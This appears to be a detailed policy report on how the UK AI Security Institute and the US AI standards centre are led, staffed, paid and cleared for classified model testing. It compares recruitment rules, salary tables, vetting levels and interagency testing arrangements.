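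The announcement did not give the task force any stated authority over the centre, but the task force may still matter to the next director. Clayton is now responsible for coordinating all federal AI work, which overlaps with what Kratsios and Cairncross were doing, and has more direct access to the president than NIST or the centre. The Office of Personnel Management could also make it easier for the centre to hire researchers, if the task force took an interest in that.

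Eight days later The Information reported that the administration planned to move three unnamed senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department showed the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to where the White House makes its decisions on AI.

Each official's account favours their own side. The Commerce official describes Lutnick as generously inviting the White House in, while the White House official describes Commerce as failing to coordinate. Both agree that authority over the centre was moving out of the Commerce Department.

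The move would also be a large loss for a small organisation. Transformer estimated in July that the UK institute had more than three times as many staff as the centre. Three people could be most of the senior staff between the acting director and the research teams.

It is uncertain whether the centre's staff have moved. Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report "informally" to a White House office that the article does not name. That fits the October plan, but it could also mean that people are staying in their Commerce jobs while taking instructions from the White House. An informal arrangement is easier to set up than a transfer but harder for Congress or anyone else to examine.

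Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might politicise the centre's decisions, or alter or mute its findings to please AI companies. Others thought that being closer to Trump could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The critics can point to the June order to stop publishing, which came about two months after Lutnick's reported invitation to Kratsios and Cairncross. But that order doesn't show that findings were altered, and the stated reason for the pause was the new executive order. The centre's allocation had not grown by November, so there was little to support the hope of more money.

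The centre had no permanent director on 8 November, and the Commerce Department does not appear to have named one by early December, although it had promised more than four months earlier to do so within weeks. As far as the public record shows, Raman is therefore still the acting head. He probably shares day-to-day authority with whichever White House officials the staff now report to.

### Respect and trust

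The centre's director has to recruit machine learning researchers and know which of their results to take seriously. The director also has to persuade the White House to listen, and not to interfere with the tests if the results are awkward. Few people can do both, and the two requirements partly conflict, because a researcher usually earns the respect of other researchers by working at a leading AI company, and the government may be in a dispute with that company when the job opens.

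Burns had the researchers' respect but not the White House's trust, and lasted days. Fall had served Trump before and knew the White House well, but he still had little influence on the main decision of his three months. These are only two cases, but they suggest that political trust was enough to get the job without bringing much influence.

Candidates will know this history, which may be one reason why the search for the next leader has taken so long. A researcher would have to give up a much better-paid post for one that the White House might take away in the first week, and an experienced administrator might prefer a job with fewer bosses. But the administration's changing plans for the centre would also give any sensible candidate a reason to wait.

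### What would career status have changed?

American career officials have more job protection than political appointees. After a probationary period, usually a year or two, the government can normally dismiss them only for misconduct or poor performance, and they can appeal. Political appointees can lose their jobs at any time, but they are more likely to know the president's staff and to hear about a decision before it is made.

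Career status would not have protected Burns, who would still have been on probation. It might help somebody like Christiano, who has outlasted a president and at least three directors. But his terms of employment are not public, and he may have kept his job because a head of AI safety attracts less attention than a director. His case shows that an institute can keep its scientific leadership through changes of president and director if that leadership ranks one level below the director.

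Job security protects researchers from dismissal, but it does not protect their work. In June the administration stopped the centre's reports without having to dismiss any researchers. A scientist with complete job security could have kept testing models all summer, but could have sent the results only to the officials who had ordered the pause.

The UK institute has also changed directors often, but each of its three directors already knew the government well. De Zoete's past work for a Conservative prime minister did not disqualify him under Labour, whereas a connection with Anthropic seems to have disqualified Burns in Washington. This is partly due to luck and the small number of people in Britain who know the field, as well as to civil service rules.

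Some members of Congress want to protect the centre by writing it into law. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, has called for making it a permanent unit of NIST, and in late June a House committee considered a bill to do so, the AI Security and Innovation Act. Transformer argued that this would make it harder for a hostile administration to abolish the centre and might help it to recruit. It would protect the director less. Unless Congress also gives the director a fixed term or limits the grounds for dismissal, a president could still remove a director as quickly as Burns, who was removed after four days.

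The same bill calls for a study of whether to take the centre out of NIST, and some lawmakers have discussed moving it to the departments of Energy, State or War (as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department). The Department of Energy is perhaps the most promising of these, since it has supercomputers and long experience of employing scientists on secret work. But moving the centre would not settle who chooses its director. Unless the White House and the new parent department agreed on a candidate before the new director started work, the centre could lose another director in the same way.

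## How can a government hire and pay machine learning researchers?

A government normally fills a post by advertising it, comparing the applicants and offering the best one a salary on a fixed scale. These rules guard against favouritism, but they make it hard to hire machine learning researchers, who can often get a quicker and much larger offer from an AI company. The UK institute uses a legal exception to open competition and pays an allowance that roughly doubles a researcher's basic salary. The US centre can also skip parts of the usual competition, but its pay scale for researchers stops at $197,200 a year.

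### Slow competitions and fixed pay

Britain has recruited its civil servants on merit since the Northcote-Trevelyan report of 1854, which attacked giving government jobs to relatives and political friends. Parliament made merit a legal requirement in the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010. The Civil Service Commission, an independent regulator, publishes the detailed rules and audits how departments follow them. Its chief executive, Owen, says in *Exceptions to recruitment on merit* that the aim is that "the best person gets the role". For the most senior posts, a commissioner chairs the recruitment from start to finish.

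A fair competition takes time, because everyone needs a chance to apply and the panel has to compare all the applicants. In the field the institute was recruiting from, a new recruit normally starts work one week after applying, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The institute's search for a director in 2026 lasted from June to August. That is fairly quick for a senior public post, but a researcher with another offer would probably have accepted that offer before the search ended.

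The second obstacle is pay, because a newcomer to the civil service usually cannot negotiate a starting salary. The AI Security Institute's *Strategy Lead* advert, for a policy job, gave a range of £54,415 to £64,995 but said new entrants should expect to join at the minimum. Senior officials also have central pay bands, and the UK government's *Guidance on the Senior Civil Service pay award 2025-26* told departments to get agreement before deviating from that year's award. Ministers also put off raising the top of the three main senior bands.

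The civil service has a separate pay framework for digital and data specialists, but the institute keeps its research jobs outside it on the grounds that they require deep expertise in frontier AI.

### Section 12 and recruitment exceptions

Section 12 of the 2010 Act lets the Commission "except" an appointment from fair and open competition if the needs of the civil service justify it, or if the exception would allow the civil service to take part in a government employment scheme, such as those for veterans and people who grew up in care. The institute relies on the first reason.

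A department that wants a recruitment exception has to explain why it cannot hold an open competition and why no existing official has the skills. For the institute, DSIT argued that the team had to start work quickly to meet an urgent goal, and that nobody elsewhere in government had the specialised AI skills it needed. Both arguments were strong in 2024, but the first has since become weaker because the institute now has more than 100 technical staff and is no longer setting itself up.

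Departments approve most exceptions themselves, and the Commission audits them afterwards. But a department needs the Commission's approval in advance if:

- the salary or grade reaches the minimum for Pay Band 2, the senior civil service band for directors (£97,000 when Owen described the rules)
- the appointment is for more than two years
- it wants to extend or change an appointment that the Commission approved at that level
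- the same person has had another exception within the past 12 months.

The Commission can agree, refuse, or agree with conditions, for example by shortening the appointment.

Under the salary rule, the institute would have had to make a separate case to the regulator for each of its better-paid engineers. The rule makes sense for ordinary officials, because anyone who earns that much probably runs a large team and spends public money, but a machine learning engineer can earn as much without managing anybody.

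### How Class Approvals work

The institute took this problem to the Commission in 2024, and together they piloted what the Commission calls "Class Approvals", which let a department make several exceptional appointments before it knows who the people will be. The Commission also grants bulk approvals, which cover a group of people the department has already chosen. The difference matters to the institute because candidates it has already chosen are waiting for an answer.

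The process goes roughly like this:

1. The department makes a business case for a type of job instead of a particular person.
2. The Commission sets conditions on the kinds of role and on how the institute must assess candidates, including technical and behavioural interviews.
3. The institute interviews people and makes offers without asking the Commission about each one.
4. It reports the details of each appointee to the Commission at regular intervals.
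5. The Commission checks that the institute has kept to the conditions, and decides whether to let it hire more people this way.

The Commission allowed DSIT only a small number of appointments at first, and raised the allowance once the institute had shown that it would report properly. The Commission calls this "earned autonomy". It has not said how large the allowance is.

The Civil Service Commission publishes the names of people who join at Pay Band 2 or above. According to its *Operational transparency note November 2025* (2025), it does this monthly for individual exceptions and twice a year for class and bulk approvals. One of the half-yearly lists, *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025), includes 15 people at the institute, each on a 24-month temporary appointment. That is the longest term a department can normally offer without special permission.

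The 15 were not all machine learning researchers. They included research engineers, software engineers and a head of alignment, but also a technical programme manager and a chief information security officer. Other parts of government employ information security officers, so "skills that could not be found across government" seems a slightly loose description of that role. The institute might reply that few of those officers have had to protect unreleased AI models.

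The Commission has since extended class approvals to other organisations, which it does not name. The same list includes 18 people working elsewhere in government: twelve lawyers at the competition regulator, four academics advising the Foreign Office, an adviser on improving schools and a digital specialist at DSIT. Some of these may have come in under bulk approvals instead. All 18 were on secondment, a temporary posting from another employer, so the institute was the only body on the list that used the system to hire its own staff.

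### What the exception changes

The institute still tests people it hires under an exception. The AI Security Institute's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* advert, which closed on 7 June 2026, invited public applications for the institute's Model Transparency team, which studies whether tests of AI models stay reliable as the models become harder to read. The process was at least as demanding as the one for the strategy lead, with up to six stages: an application review, a screening call, a technical assessment, a research interview, a behavioural interview and a final interview with senior leaders.

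The adverts for the strategy lead and the two leaders include the standard civil service promise to recruit "by merit on the basis of fair and open competition", but the research advert does not. Omitting it probably gives the institute control over timing. It can make an offer to a strong candidate who has passed its tests, whereas an ordinary panel has to assess everybody first and then appoint in order of merit. Even so, the institute will not often complete all six stages within a week.

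Researchers who join by exception become civil servants like any other. They must follow the Civil Service Code, which requires integrity, honesty, objectivity and impartiality, and the department remains responsible for checking their backgrounds.

The worry, as in 1854, is that people with the power to hire will choose their friends. AI safety is a small field in which many researchers have worked together at the same few companies, so an interviewer at the institute may well know the candidate. Compulsory technical interviews and publishing names help guard against favouritism. Owen insists that the Commission helped the institute "not by lowering standards" but by applying its rules flexibly. However, she runs the body that designed the scheme, and the Commission has not published any comparison of the people the institute hired by exception with those it hired through open competition.

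Exceptions do not appear to be increasing across government. The Commission considered 442 between January and November 2025, slightly fewer than in the same months of 2024 (Owen, 2025, *Reflecting on our work as 2025 ends*). Of the 442, 176 were at Pay Band 2 or above. If the Commission counts a class approval once, however many people it covers, the true number of appointments is higher.

Civil Service World's *Which departments need to improve their recruitment practices?* reported 234 breaches of the recruitment principles in 2024–25, up from 71 the year before. Common breaches included making highly paid exceptional appointments without the Civil Service Commission's approval. The Commission attributed the increase to a new audit that found breaches departments had not reported, which suggests that the earlier figure was too low. The Commission's *Appointments by Exception Delegated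 to Departments* (2026) found that by March 2026 all 70 organisations it regulates had tightened their control of the exceptions they approve themselves, but only 52 per cent had fully carried out its recommendations.

### What the UK institute pays its researchers

The institute works around the pay scales by splitting a researcher's pay into a base salary, close to what an official might earn, and a technical talent allowance. The allowance arrives in the same monthly pay, and the AI Security Institute's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI* explains to applicants that they can spend it however they like. The research advert gave these figures for 2026. The last column applies the employer's pension rate of 28.97 per cent to the base salary.

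| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total salary | Employer's pension contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £37,150 | £27,850–£37,850 | £65,000–£75,000 | about £10,800 |
| 4 | £44,195 | £40,805–£50,805 | £85,000–£95,000 | about £12,800 |
| 5 | £58,040 | £46,960–£56,960 | £105,000–£115,000 | about £16,800 |
| 6 | £71,525 | £53,475–£63,475 | £125,000–£135,000 | about £20,700 |
| 7 | £71,525 | £73,475 | £145,000 | about £20,700 |

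A researcher at level 7 gets a base salary of £71,525 and an allowance of £73,475, so the allowance is slightly more than half of the £145,000 total. The institute also pays 28.97 per cent of the base salary, about £20,700, into the researcher's pension, which brings the whole package to about £165,700. The allowance does not count towards the pension. An official on an ordinary salary of £145,000 would get pension contributions of about £42,000 a year, about £21,300 more than the researcher.

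Levels 6 and 7 have the same base salary, so promotion from one to the other raises only the allowance. The institute seems to have reached the highest base salary it could offer and used the allowance for everything above that.

Few newcomers start at the top of the pay scale. The AI Security Institute expected to fill the Model Transparency post at level 4, or possibly level 5 for an exceptional candidate. These salaries are competitive with those at other public research bodies. In October 2026 the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, offered £96,000 to £115,000 for a permanent senior scientist post working on language models (*Distinguished Scientist, Sovereign Language Modelling*). That is close to the AI Security Institute's level 5 salary.

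The pay scale also affects who appears on the Commission's published lists. The 2025 list includes research engineers and software engineers at Pay Band 2 level, although no base salary on the institute's 2026 scale is close to £97,000. The Commission must therefore be counting the allowance as salary. If so, a researcher at level 5 or above needs the Commission's approval and will normally appear on a public list, while the department can approve a researcher at level 3 or 4 itself.

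### A researcher and a strategy lead

The strategy lead has one of the institute's most responsible policy jobs. The institute wanted "a seasoned Whitehall operator" to lead all its general advice to ministers on AI security and to remove legal obstacles to its research. Recent work of this kind included reforms to the Computer Misuse Act, the main British law against hacking, and to the rules on testing models for explicit material. A newcomer to the civil service would earn £54,415 in this job, plus a pension contribution of £15,764.

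A level 7 researcher, at the top of the research scale, earns almost 2.7 times the strategy lead's minimum salary of £54,415. Level 5 is a better match for the strategy lead. Its base salary of £58,040 falls inside the strategy lead's range, so the civil service appears to regard the two jobs as being at a similar level. The level 5 researcher receives at least £46,960 on top of that base salary for having skills that AI companies want.

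At level 4, the researcher has a lower base salary than the strategy lead, which implies a more junior job, but earns between £30,000 and £41,000 more in total. The strategy lead's only financial advantage is a pension contribution about £3,000 larger.

### The two leaders' salaries

The pay gap was widest in the most senior jobs. In June 2026 the AI Security Institute offered £230,000 to £240,000 for a Chief Research Officer and £100,000 to £162,500 for a Director, although the two were to lead the institute as equals. The Chief Research Officer would have started on at least £67,500 more than the Director.

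The Chief Research Officer's full salary, unlike a researcher's, also counted towards the pension. At a salary of £230,000, the department would have contributed £66,631 a year, more than the strategy lead's salary.

The Director's salary range looks normal for a government director. That summer, the Cabinet Office offered almost the same maximum for an official to promote the use of AI across departments (Civil Service World, *Cabinet Office offers up to £163k for AI innovation director*, 2026). A Director on the minimum would have earned less than every researcher at level 5 or above. These are advertised salaries, and de Zoete's actual pay may differ.

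The Chief Research Officer post was still unfilled in early December, but this is only weak evidence that £240,000 was too little. The best candidates may have had other reasons to say no, such as the terms of shares they owned in an AI company or a reluctance to move to London.

### Are these gaps fair?

The pay gap is fair, and perhaps too small, if salaries should reflect what other employers would pay. It is hard to justify if they should reflect responsibility, because the strategy lead can do as much good or harm as a researcher. If the strategy lead explains a finding badly, a minister may ignore a real danger, even if the researchers ran the test well.

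The researchers' terms are worse in other ways. The 15 people on the 2025 list had two-year appointments, while career officials usually have permanent posts. Part of the allowance can therefore be seen as payment for insecurity and a smaller pension. But the allowance is generous, since a level 5 researcher who stayed only two years would receive about £94,000 in allowances on top of base salary.

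There seems to be no published survey or study of how the institute's staff feel about the pay gap. The adverts show how large it is but not whether officials resent it, and people who join a technical organisation may expect engineers to earn more. It would be useful to know whether officials leave the institute sooner than they leave other parts of the same department.

The allowance probably also discourages researchers from moving into policy roles. It goes with technical jobs, so a researcher who moved would presumably lose it, and with it about half their pay. This is a problem because the institute needs people who understand both the experiments and the ministers. An official who learned enough machine learning to move into a technical job would get a large pay rise.

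The institute could narrow the gap by giving its best officials an allowance too. But other departments would then want the same for theirs, and the Treasury would find it hard to explain why a strategy lead working on AI should be paid more than one working on hospitals. Scarcity is a weaker argument for paying an allowance to policy officials than to researchers, because the civil service trains many policy officials, while few people can do the researchers' jobs.

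### How far short of company pay?

Even the institute's highest salaries are small next to the multimillion-dollar packages that, according to The New York Times, many of its staff turned down. A $2 million package is worth about £1.5 million, or ten times the level 7 salary. But such packages often consist largely of shares that an employee receives over several years. Spread over four years, the same package would be worth about two and a half times the level 7 salary each year, before any rise in the share price.

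The offers that staff turned down are probably not typical, because newspapers tend to hear about the largest ones. A level 4 research engineer may be giving up much less. Still, no plausible civil service allowance could match the top offers. Instead of trying to match them, the institute offers researchers early access to unreleased models, plenty of computing power, and the freedom to choose research with no commercial use. The allowance only has to be large enough for people who want those things to afford to live in London.

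### The American tools

The US centre uses the pay system of its parent agency, NIST. Most federal employees are on a scale of 15 grades, each with ten steps, and usually start on the lowest step. NIST has merged these grades into five broad bands and links raises to performance. In 2026, scientists and engineers in the Washington area earn $121,785 to $187,093 in band IV and $169,279 to $197,200 in band V (NIST, 2026). A manager can therefore offer a strong candidate up to $65,000 more than a weaker one within band IV.

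The $197,200 ceiling equals the salary for level IV of the Executive Schedule, the pay scale for senior political appointees (Federal Register, 2026). NIST also applies the ceiling to most managers, so someone who runs a team of researchers may earn no more than its best-paid member.

The American ceiling is worth about £146,000 at about $1.35 to the pound, almost exactly the British level 7 salary. But the ceiling is absolute, whereas the UK institute was able to offer its Chief Research Officer the equivalent of more than $310,000. The centre also has an office in San Francisco, where it competes with the AI companies based there.

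The American system is more equal. NIST's administrative staff have the same pay ceilings in bands IV and V as its scientists, so a senior administrator at the centre can earn as much as a senior researcher. When the centre was called CAISI, it advertised a job writing technical guidelines for AI at $85,447 to $187,093, a range that overlaps heavily with what it offered researchers. Nobody gets an allowance for machine learning expertise, which avoids the British pay gap but leaves the centre with less to offer the people hardest to recruit.

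The centre has more freedom in how it chooses people. In February 2026 it advertised for technical staff to assess frontier models at $121,785 to $197,200 a year (NIST's *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* (2026)). It used direct-hire authority, which is available to federal agencies for jobs with a severe shortage of candidates. Normally an agency scores the applicants, ranks them and gives preference to military veterans. With direct-hire authority, the manager receives every applicant who meets the minimum requirements and can pick any of them.

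| Tool | What it permits that ordinary hiring does not | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| NIST pay bands | A starting salary anywhere in a wide band, and raises based on performance | $197,200 a year |
| Direct-hire authority | Choosing any qualified applicant, without ranking or veterans' preference | Only for occupations with a severe shortage; some displaced federal staff keep priority |
| Fixed-term appointment | Extending a job for up to four years without a new competition | The job may begin with a one-year trial |
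| Guest researchers and research associates | Bringing in somebody who does not take a federal job | Depends on an agreement with another organisation |
| University secondment | Borrowing an academic who keeps their university post | The university has to agree to release them |

The trial year is a serious drawback for anyone leaving a secure job. When it ends, the employee has to leave unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping them "advances the public interest". NIST can consider the agency's needs as well as the person's work, so a good researcher could lose the job because priorities had changed.

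Direct hire also leaves some old rules in place. The government has no job category for machine learning researchers, so the centre recruited them as IT specialists. Applicants had to show experience of "customer service" and "attention to detail". For the February post, they could not use a degree to qualify, so a new PhD with an outstanding thesis would still have needed a year of relevant work. For one cyber job, the centre accepted only people who already held a top-secret clearance, which excludes most researchers at AI companies.

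### Borrowing researchers

The centre can avoid the pay ceiling by working with people who stay on somebody else's payroll. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, published on 19 December 2025, called for AI experts to help with 17 tasks that the Trump administration had given the centre. It offered federal jobs, guest researcher arrangements and collaborations with nonprofits, and sought software engineers, AI researchers, biologists, cyber experts and measurement specialists. In March 2026, Smith (2026) reported the call for federal contractors in *NIST’s CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*.

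Universities can lend staff in several ways. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, a federal agency can borrow an academic for up to two years, and then for two more, while the university remains the employer. Through NIST's PREP programme, universities supply researchers for joint projects. These jobs do not necessarily pay well. SURA's *NIST PREP Research Associate in Performance of Machine Learning and AI Implementation* offered $84,480 for a post in NIST's economics office, less than the bottom of the range for the centre's guidelines job. It is not clear how many of the centre's researchers have come from universities under either arrangement.

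Researchers on loan are useful for projects with a clear end, such as designing a new test. They are less useful for urgent evaluations of unreleased models, because a company may not want someone with another employer to see its product, and the researcher may have to return to teaching halfway through.

By late 2026 the centre had stopped recruiting, which was its larger problem. According to its website, updated on 30 September, none of its six teams was hiring (NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*). One team still took research associates through a National Academies fellowship programme, which has application rounds in February and August. In October the UK institute listed eight openings, although at least four were only invitations to express interest.

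NIST did not explain the halt. It may have been waiting for the centre's leadership to settle, or it may have lacked the money. The centre's $10 million for 2026 would pay for about 50 researchers at the top of the scale, with nothing left for computers, offices or benefits.

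## What do security clearances allow, and whom do they shut out?

A researcher who joins the UK institute from an AI company in California may wait years for clearance to read secret material, because clearance depends on checks into a person's past, and British officials can check a life in Britain much more easily than one abroad. The institute therefore hires foreigners for its open research but reserves its chemical and biological team for people who have lived in Britain for years. The US centre employs only American citizens, and for some jobs it has considered only people who already held a very high clearance.

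### The British levels

The British government sorts its information into three classes. OFFICIAL covers most everyday work. SECRET covers material whose exposure could do serious damage, for example to military operations, and TOP SECRET covers the most sensitive material, including much intelligence. "Classified" usually refers to the upper two classes.

The department responsible for a post decides how much vetting the post needs. The table combines the official guidance, *National security vetting*, with the residency periods that the AI Security Institute lists for applicants.

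| Level | What it allows | Main checks | Usual UK residency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline standard (BPSS) | OFFICIAL material | Identity, right to work, employment history, recent criminal record | None stated |
| Counter-terrorist check (CTC) | Work near public figures at risk of attack, with information useful to terrorists, or unescorted at certain sensitive sites | Security questionnaire, full criminal record, records of the Security Service (MI5) | Two years or more |
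| Security check (SC) | Regular, unsupervised access to SECRET material and occasional, supervised access to TOP SECRET | Credit and financial history | Two years or more |
| Developed vetting (DV) | Regular, unsupervised access to TOP SECRET material | Full review of finances, long interview, interviews with referees | Ten years or more |

Each level adds to the checks before it. Every civil servant has to meet the baseline standard, though it is not formally a clearance. The counter-terrorist check's place in the list is misleading, because it is meant to protect people and buildings and does not give access to SECRET files. Developed vetting is by far the most intrusive level. An investigator interviews the applicant and people who know them, and reviews the applicant's assets, debts and spending, taking a spouse's or partner's finances into account.

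The ten-year figure may describe the typical case, since the careers page says "usually". The minimum may be the one in *Expression of Interest*, the institute's advert for its Chem Bio team, which says that people can apply for developed vetting if they have lived in the UK for five of the past ten years, including 12 months in a row. The difference matters to British researchers who have worked abroad. Someone who moved from London to San Francisco four years ago would meet the five-year test, but someone who moved six years ago would not.

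### A newcomer from California

Suppose an American engineer who has never lived in Britain joins the institute in January 2027. The institute can sponsor the visa, and the engineer can start work on OFFICIAL material after passing the baseline checks. The guidance allows people at this level supervised access to SECRET material in exceptional cases, with written permission from the security team, but that access is too limited for running a research programme.

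The engineer would normally become eligible for a security check in January 2029. If the institute had used a recruitment exception, the 24-month appointment would end that same month. The engineer could not join the Chem Bio team until 2032 under the five-year rule, or 2037 under the ten-year rule. So a researcher from California on a two-year "tour of duty" may never get unsupervised access to SECRET documents.

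The same applies to senior staff. A Chief Research Officer who was new to Britain and stayed only a year would leave before qualifying for the clearance that the Director needed from the start.

### Who needs clearance at the UK institute

The AI Security Institute does not publish how many of its staff hold each clearance, but judging by its job adverts, the level it requires seems to depend on the subject of the work. In 2026 the Model Transparency team asked applicants only for the baseline standard, with a "strong preference" for people eligible for the counter-terrorist check. That preference probably has more to do with access to buildings than with access to files. The institute says the team shares its findings with AI companies, allied governments and the public, which would be very difficult if the work were secret.

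People in the Chem Bio team, by contrast, must get developed vetting to take up and keep a job. They do not need it when they apply, because the institute sponsors them through the process. They need this sponsorship because people cannot request vetting themselves, and few AI companies would have had a reason to arrange it.

A project can still use staff with and without clearances. For the anthrax test that The New York Times described, an engineer without clearance could build the algorithm that sent the prompts, and a cleared biologist could judge whether the chatbot's answer would have helped anyone. The engineer would know that the safeguards had failed, but perhaps not how serious the failure was.

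### Why some tests need secret knowledge

To judge whether a chatbot's answer about a pathogen is dangerous, a tester has to know which steps people get wrong in practice. Some of this is in scientific journals, but governments know more from their own defence research and from intelligence about groups that have tried to make biological weapons. A tester without that knowledge may raise the alarm over textbook facts and miss a dull-looking answer that supplies the one step an amateur would otherwise get wrong.

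The test itself can also become dangerous. A list of hard questions about making a weapon, with correct answers for marking, is a partial set of instructions. An attacker with a results table showing which questions a public model answers correctly would know which model to use and what to ask it.

In cybersecurity, the secrets concern methods and targets. CAISI, the US centre, advertised for a cyber specialist to compare AI models' abilities with "real-world adversarial tactics". Intelligence agencies know which techniques foreign hackers use and may know of unrepaired software flaws. A model that finds one of those flaws is more worrying than a model that finds an old one, but only someone with access to the secret information can tell which kind a model has found.

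Much of the work doesn't require classified information. Researchers can measure how well a model writes code, or whether it breaks into a practice network, using only public materials. Even the American chemical and biological team works partly on general skills such as predicting the structure of molecules. The case for requiring clearance is strong for people who judge how dangerous a test result is, but much weaker for those who build the tests.

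### GCHQ, the cyber centre and Dstl

The UK institute had links with the intelligence agencies well before it put "Security" in its name. Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, sat on the first advisory board of the 2023 taskforce. Adam Beaumont came from GCHQ to run the institute and later went back. The institute has also been working with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, to plan for incidents caused by AI agents.

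The institute's defence partner is the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), which does research for the Ministry of Defence and studies protection against chemical and biological weapons at Porton Down. When the government renamed the institute in February 2025, it announced that the institute and Dstl would assess the risks of frontier AI together. This gives the institute access to specialists it would struggle to recruit, since few people have spent their careers studying these weapons and most already work for a government.

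None of these bodies has explained publicly who sees what. Dstl might write the questions and let the institute run them, or its scientists might only comment on the answers. The first arrangement would give Dstl a lot of influence over what the institute finds, but the second would require the institute to have more cleared experts of its own.

### American citizens only

According to NIST, everyone the US centre employs must be an American citizen, even if their work involves no classified information. This rule excludes many researchers at American AI companies. For example, a Brazilian working at a company in San Francisco could not take a job at the centre's office in that city, but could join the UK institute's transparency team.

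CAISI required a current TS/SCI clearance for its cyber specialist and for the biologist who would lead its chemical and biological evaluations. This clearance covers top-secret material and "sensitive compartmented information", intelligence that only people with specific approval may see. According to both adverts, the duties "require immediate access to classified intelligence". CAISI's advert for researchers to study the security of AI agents does not mention clearance.

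| Post | Who could apply | Clearance |
|---|---|---|
| UK Model Transparency researcher | Almost any nationality | Baseline standard before starting |
| UK Chem Bio team member | People with five of the past ten years in the UK | Developed vetting, which the institute sponsors |
| US agent security researcher | American citizens | None stated |
| US cyber specialist | American citizens | TS/SCI, already held |
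| US chemical and biological evaluation lead | American citizens | TS/SCI, already held |

The American approach saves the centre from waiting for background investigations, but it means recruiting from the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and their contractors. The British approach is slower but lets the institute hire a promising biologist from a university. The US centre is small and may not have been able to pay somebody for months before they could do the job.

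A blanket citizenship rule is harder to justify. It may reduce the risk of foreign spying, and unreleased AI models are valuable to spies even when no law makes them secret. But the UK institute also handles unreleased models, and it accepts that risk to have a much wider choice of researchers.

In a June 2026 memorandum, Trump ordered the federal personnel office to ease the shortage of cleared experts by creating an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve", a pool of outside experts vetted in advance, according to Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*. The reserve could save months in an emergency, if enough researchers are willing to be vetted for work that may never come.

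### The TRAINS taskforce and the nuclear laboratories

The US centre can also draw on the knowledge of agencies whose staff already have clearance. In November 2024 it set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it chairs. The first members came from the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency (NSA, the American counterpart of GCHQ) and the National Institutes of Health. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, they would work on new tests, joint risk assessments and red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers, across subjects ranging from nuclear and biological security to conventional weapons.

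The taskforce continued after the president changed and the centre was renamed. In March, slides from NIST (2026) still listed roughly the original members. According to the slides, the centre passed its findings to national security agencies "for use in their mission space". By early May the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies. Either it grew quickly that spring or NIST had begun to count agencies inside the larger departments separately.

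Ten of the Energy Department's national laboratories joined at the start, including the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2024). The most important for weapons work are Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, which belong to the department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear warheads. These three have secure buildings and experts on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and Horizon thinks secret evaluations could move there if the centre loses that work.

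Anthropic's work with the NNSA shows how secret knowledge can improve a public product. The agency could not share its secrets with the company, which did not want to hand over its users' conversations. In 2025 Anthropic said the agency had instead supplied a list of warning signs, which the company used to build a filter that separates harmful questions about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about nuclear power or medicine. The engineers who maintain the filter do not need to know why each sign is on the list. In early tests on artificial conversations, it classified about 96 per cent of them correctly.

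### Testing models on secret networks

If a government scientist types a secret question into an ordinary chatbot, the question goes to the company's computers, where people without clearance may be able to read it. The scientist therefore needs the model to run on a network the government has approved for secrets.

The US centre's May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI "support testing in classified environments", according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Experts from other agencies may take part in the tests and give feedback through TRAINS. Companies often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, because testers learn little about a model's knowledge when it refuses to answer. The centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, but NIST did not say how many had used secret material. It also did not say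 whether a company would install its model on a government computer or keep control of it on its own secure service, which a company worried about theft would presumably prefer.

Four weeks later Trump gave the most secret part of cyber testing to other agencies. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) orders the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides which models are powerful enough for special treatment. The Commerce Department, acting through NIST, is only one of the bodies to consult. The order does not mention TRAINS, although two of the three agencies in charge had belonged to it from the start.

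The taskforce may therefore continue for biology and chemistry while losing its most urgent subject. NIST last updated its page about TRAINS on 4 May, before the order, so the taskforce's present state is uncertain. The centre and the NSA still cooperate in other ways, and in October they issued joint advice on handling AI incidents (NSA, 2026).

### What secrecy gains and costs

Security clearances mainly help the institutes judge the worst risks better. An intelligence agency will not explain a weapons threat to people it has not vetted, and a test designed without that explanation may measure the wrong thing. Clearance also gives the institutes some standing with security officials, who are more likely to act on a warning if they know the people who wrote it have seen the same intelligence.

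Losing candidates is probably a more serious problem than delay, which an institute can plan for. The best candidate for a biology job may be a foreigner who arrived last year, or someone with a good reason not to want an investigator asking about a partner's debts. AI companies do not generally need to require long residence or citizenship, so they can hire that person the same month.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to catch. Machine learning researchers normally find errors by showing results to colleagues, but a cleared team can show its results to only a few. The person who knows most about a statistical problem may work in the next room without permission to see the data. A company's engineers can also struggle to repair a fault that the testers are allowed to describe only in outline.

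Outsiders have even less information. When the White House settled the details of its voluntary cyber tests in August 2026, an official did not immediately say what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). That month, Taylor (2026), whose biography credits him with establishing the US centre, argued in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* for public safety benchmarks that people can interpret. OpenAI and others wanted a civilian agency to do the evaluations. Senator Ted Budd praised the NSA's expertise but wanted it to work alongside the centre because, his office said, open findings help "the entire research ecosystem".

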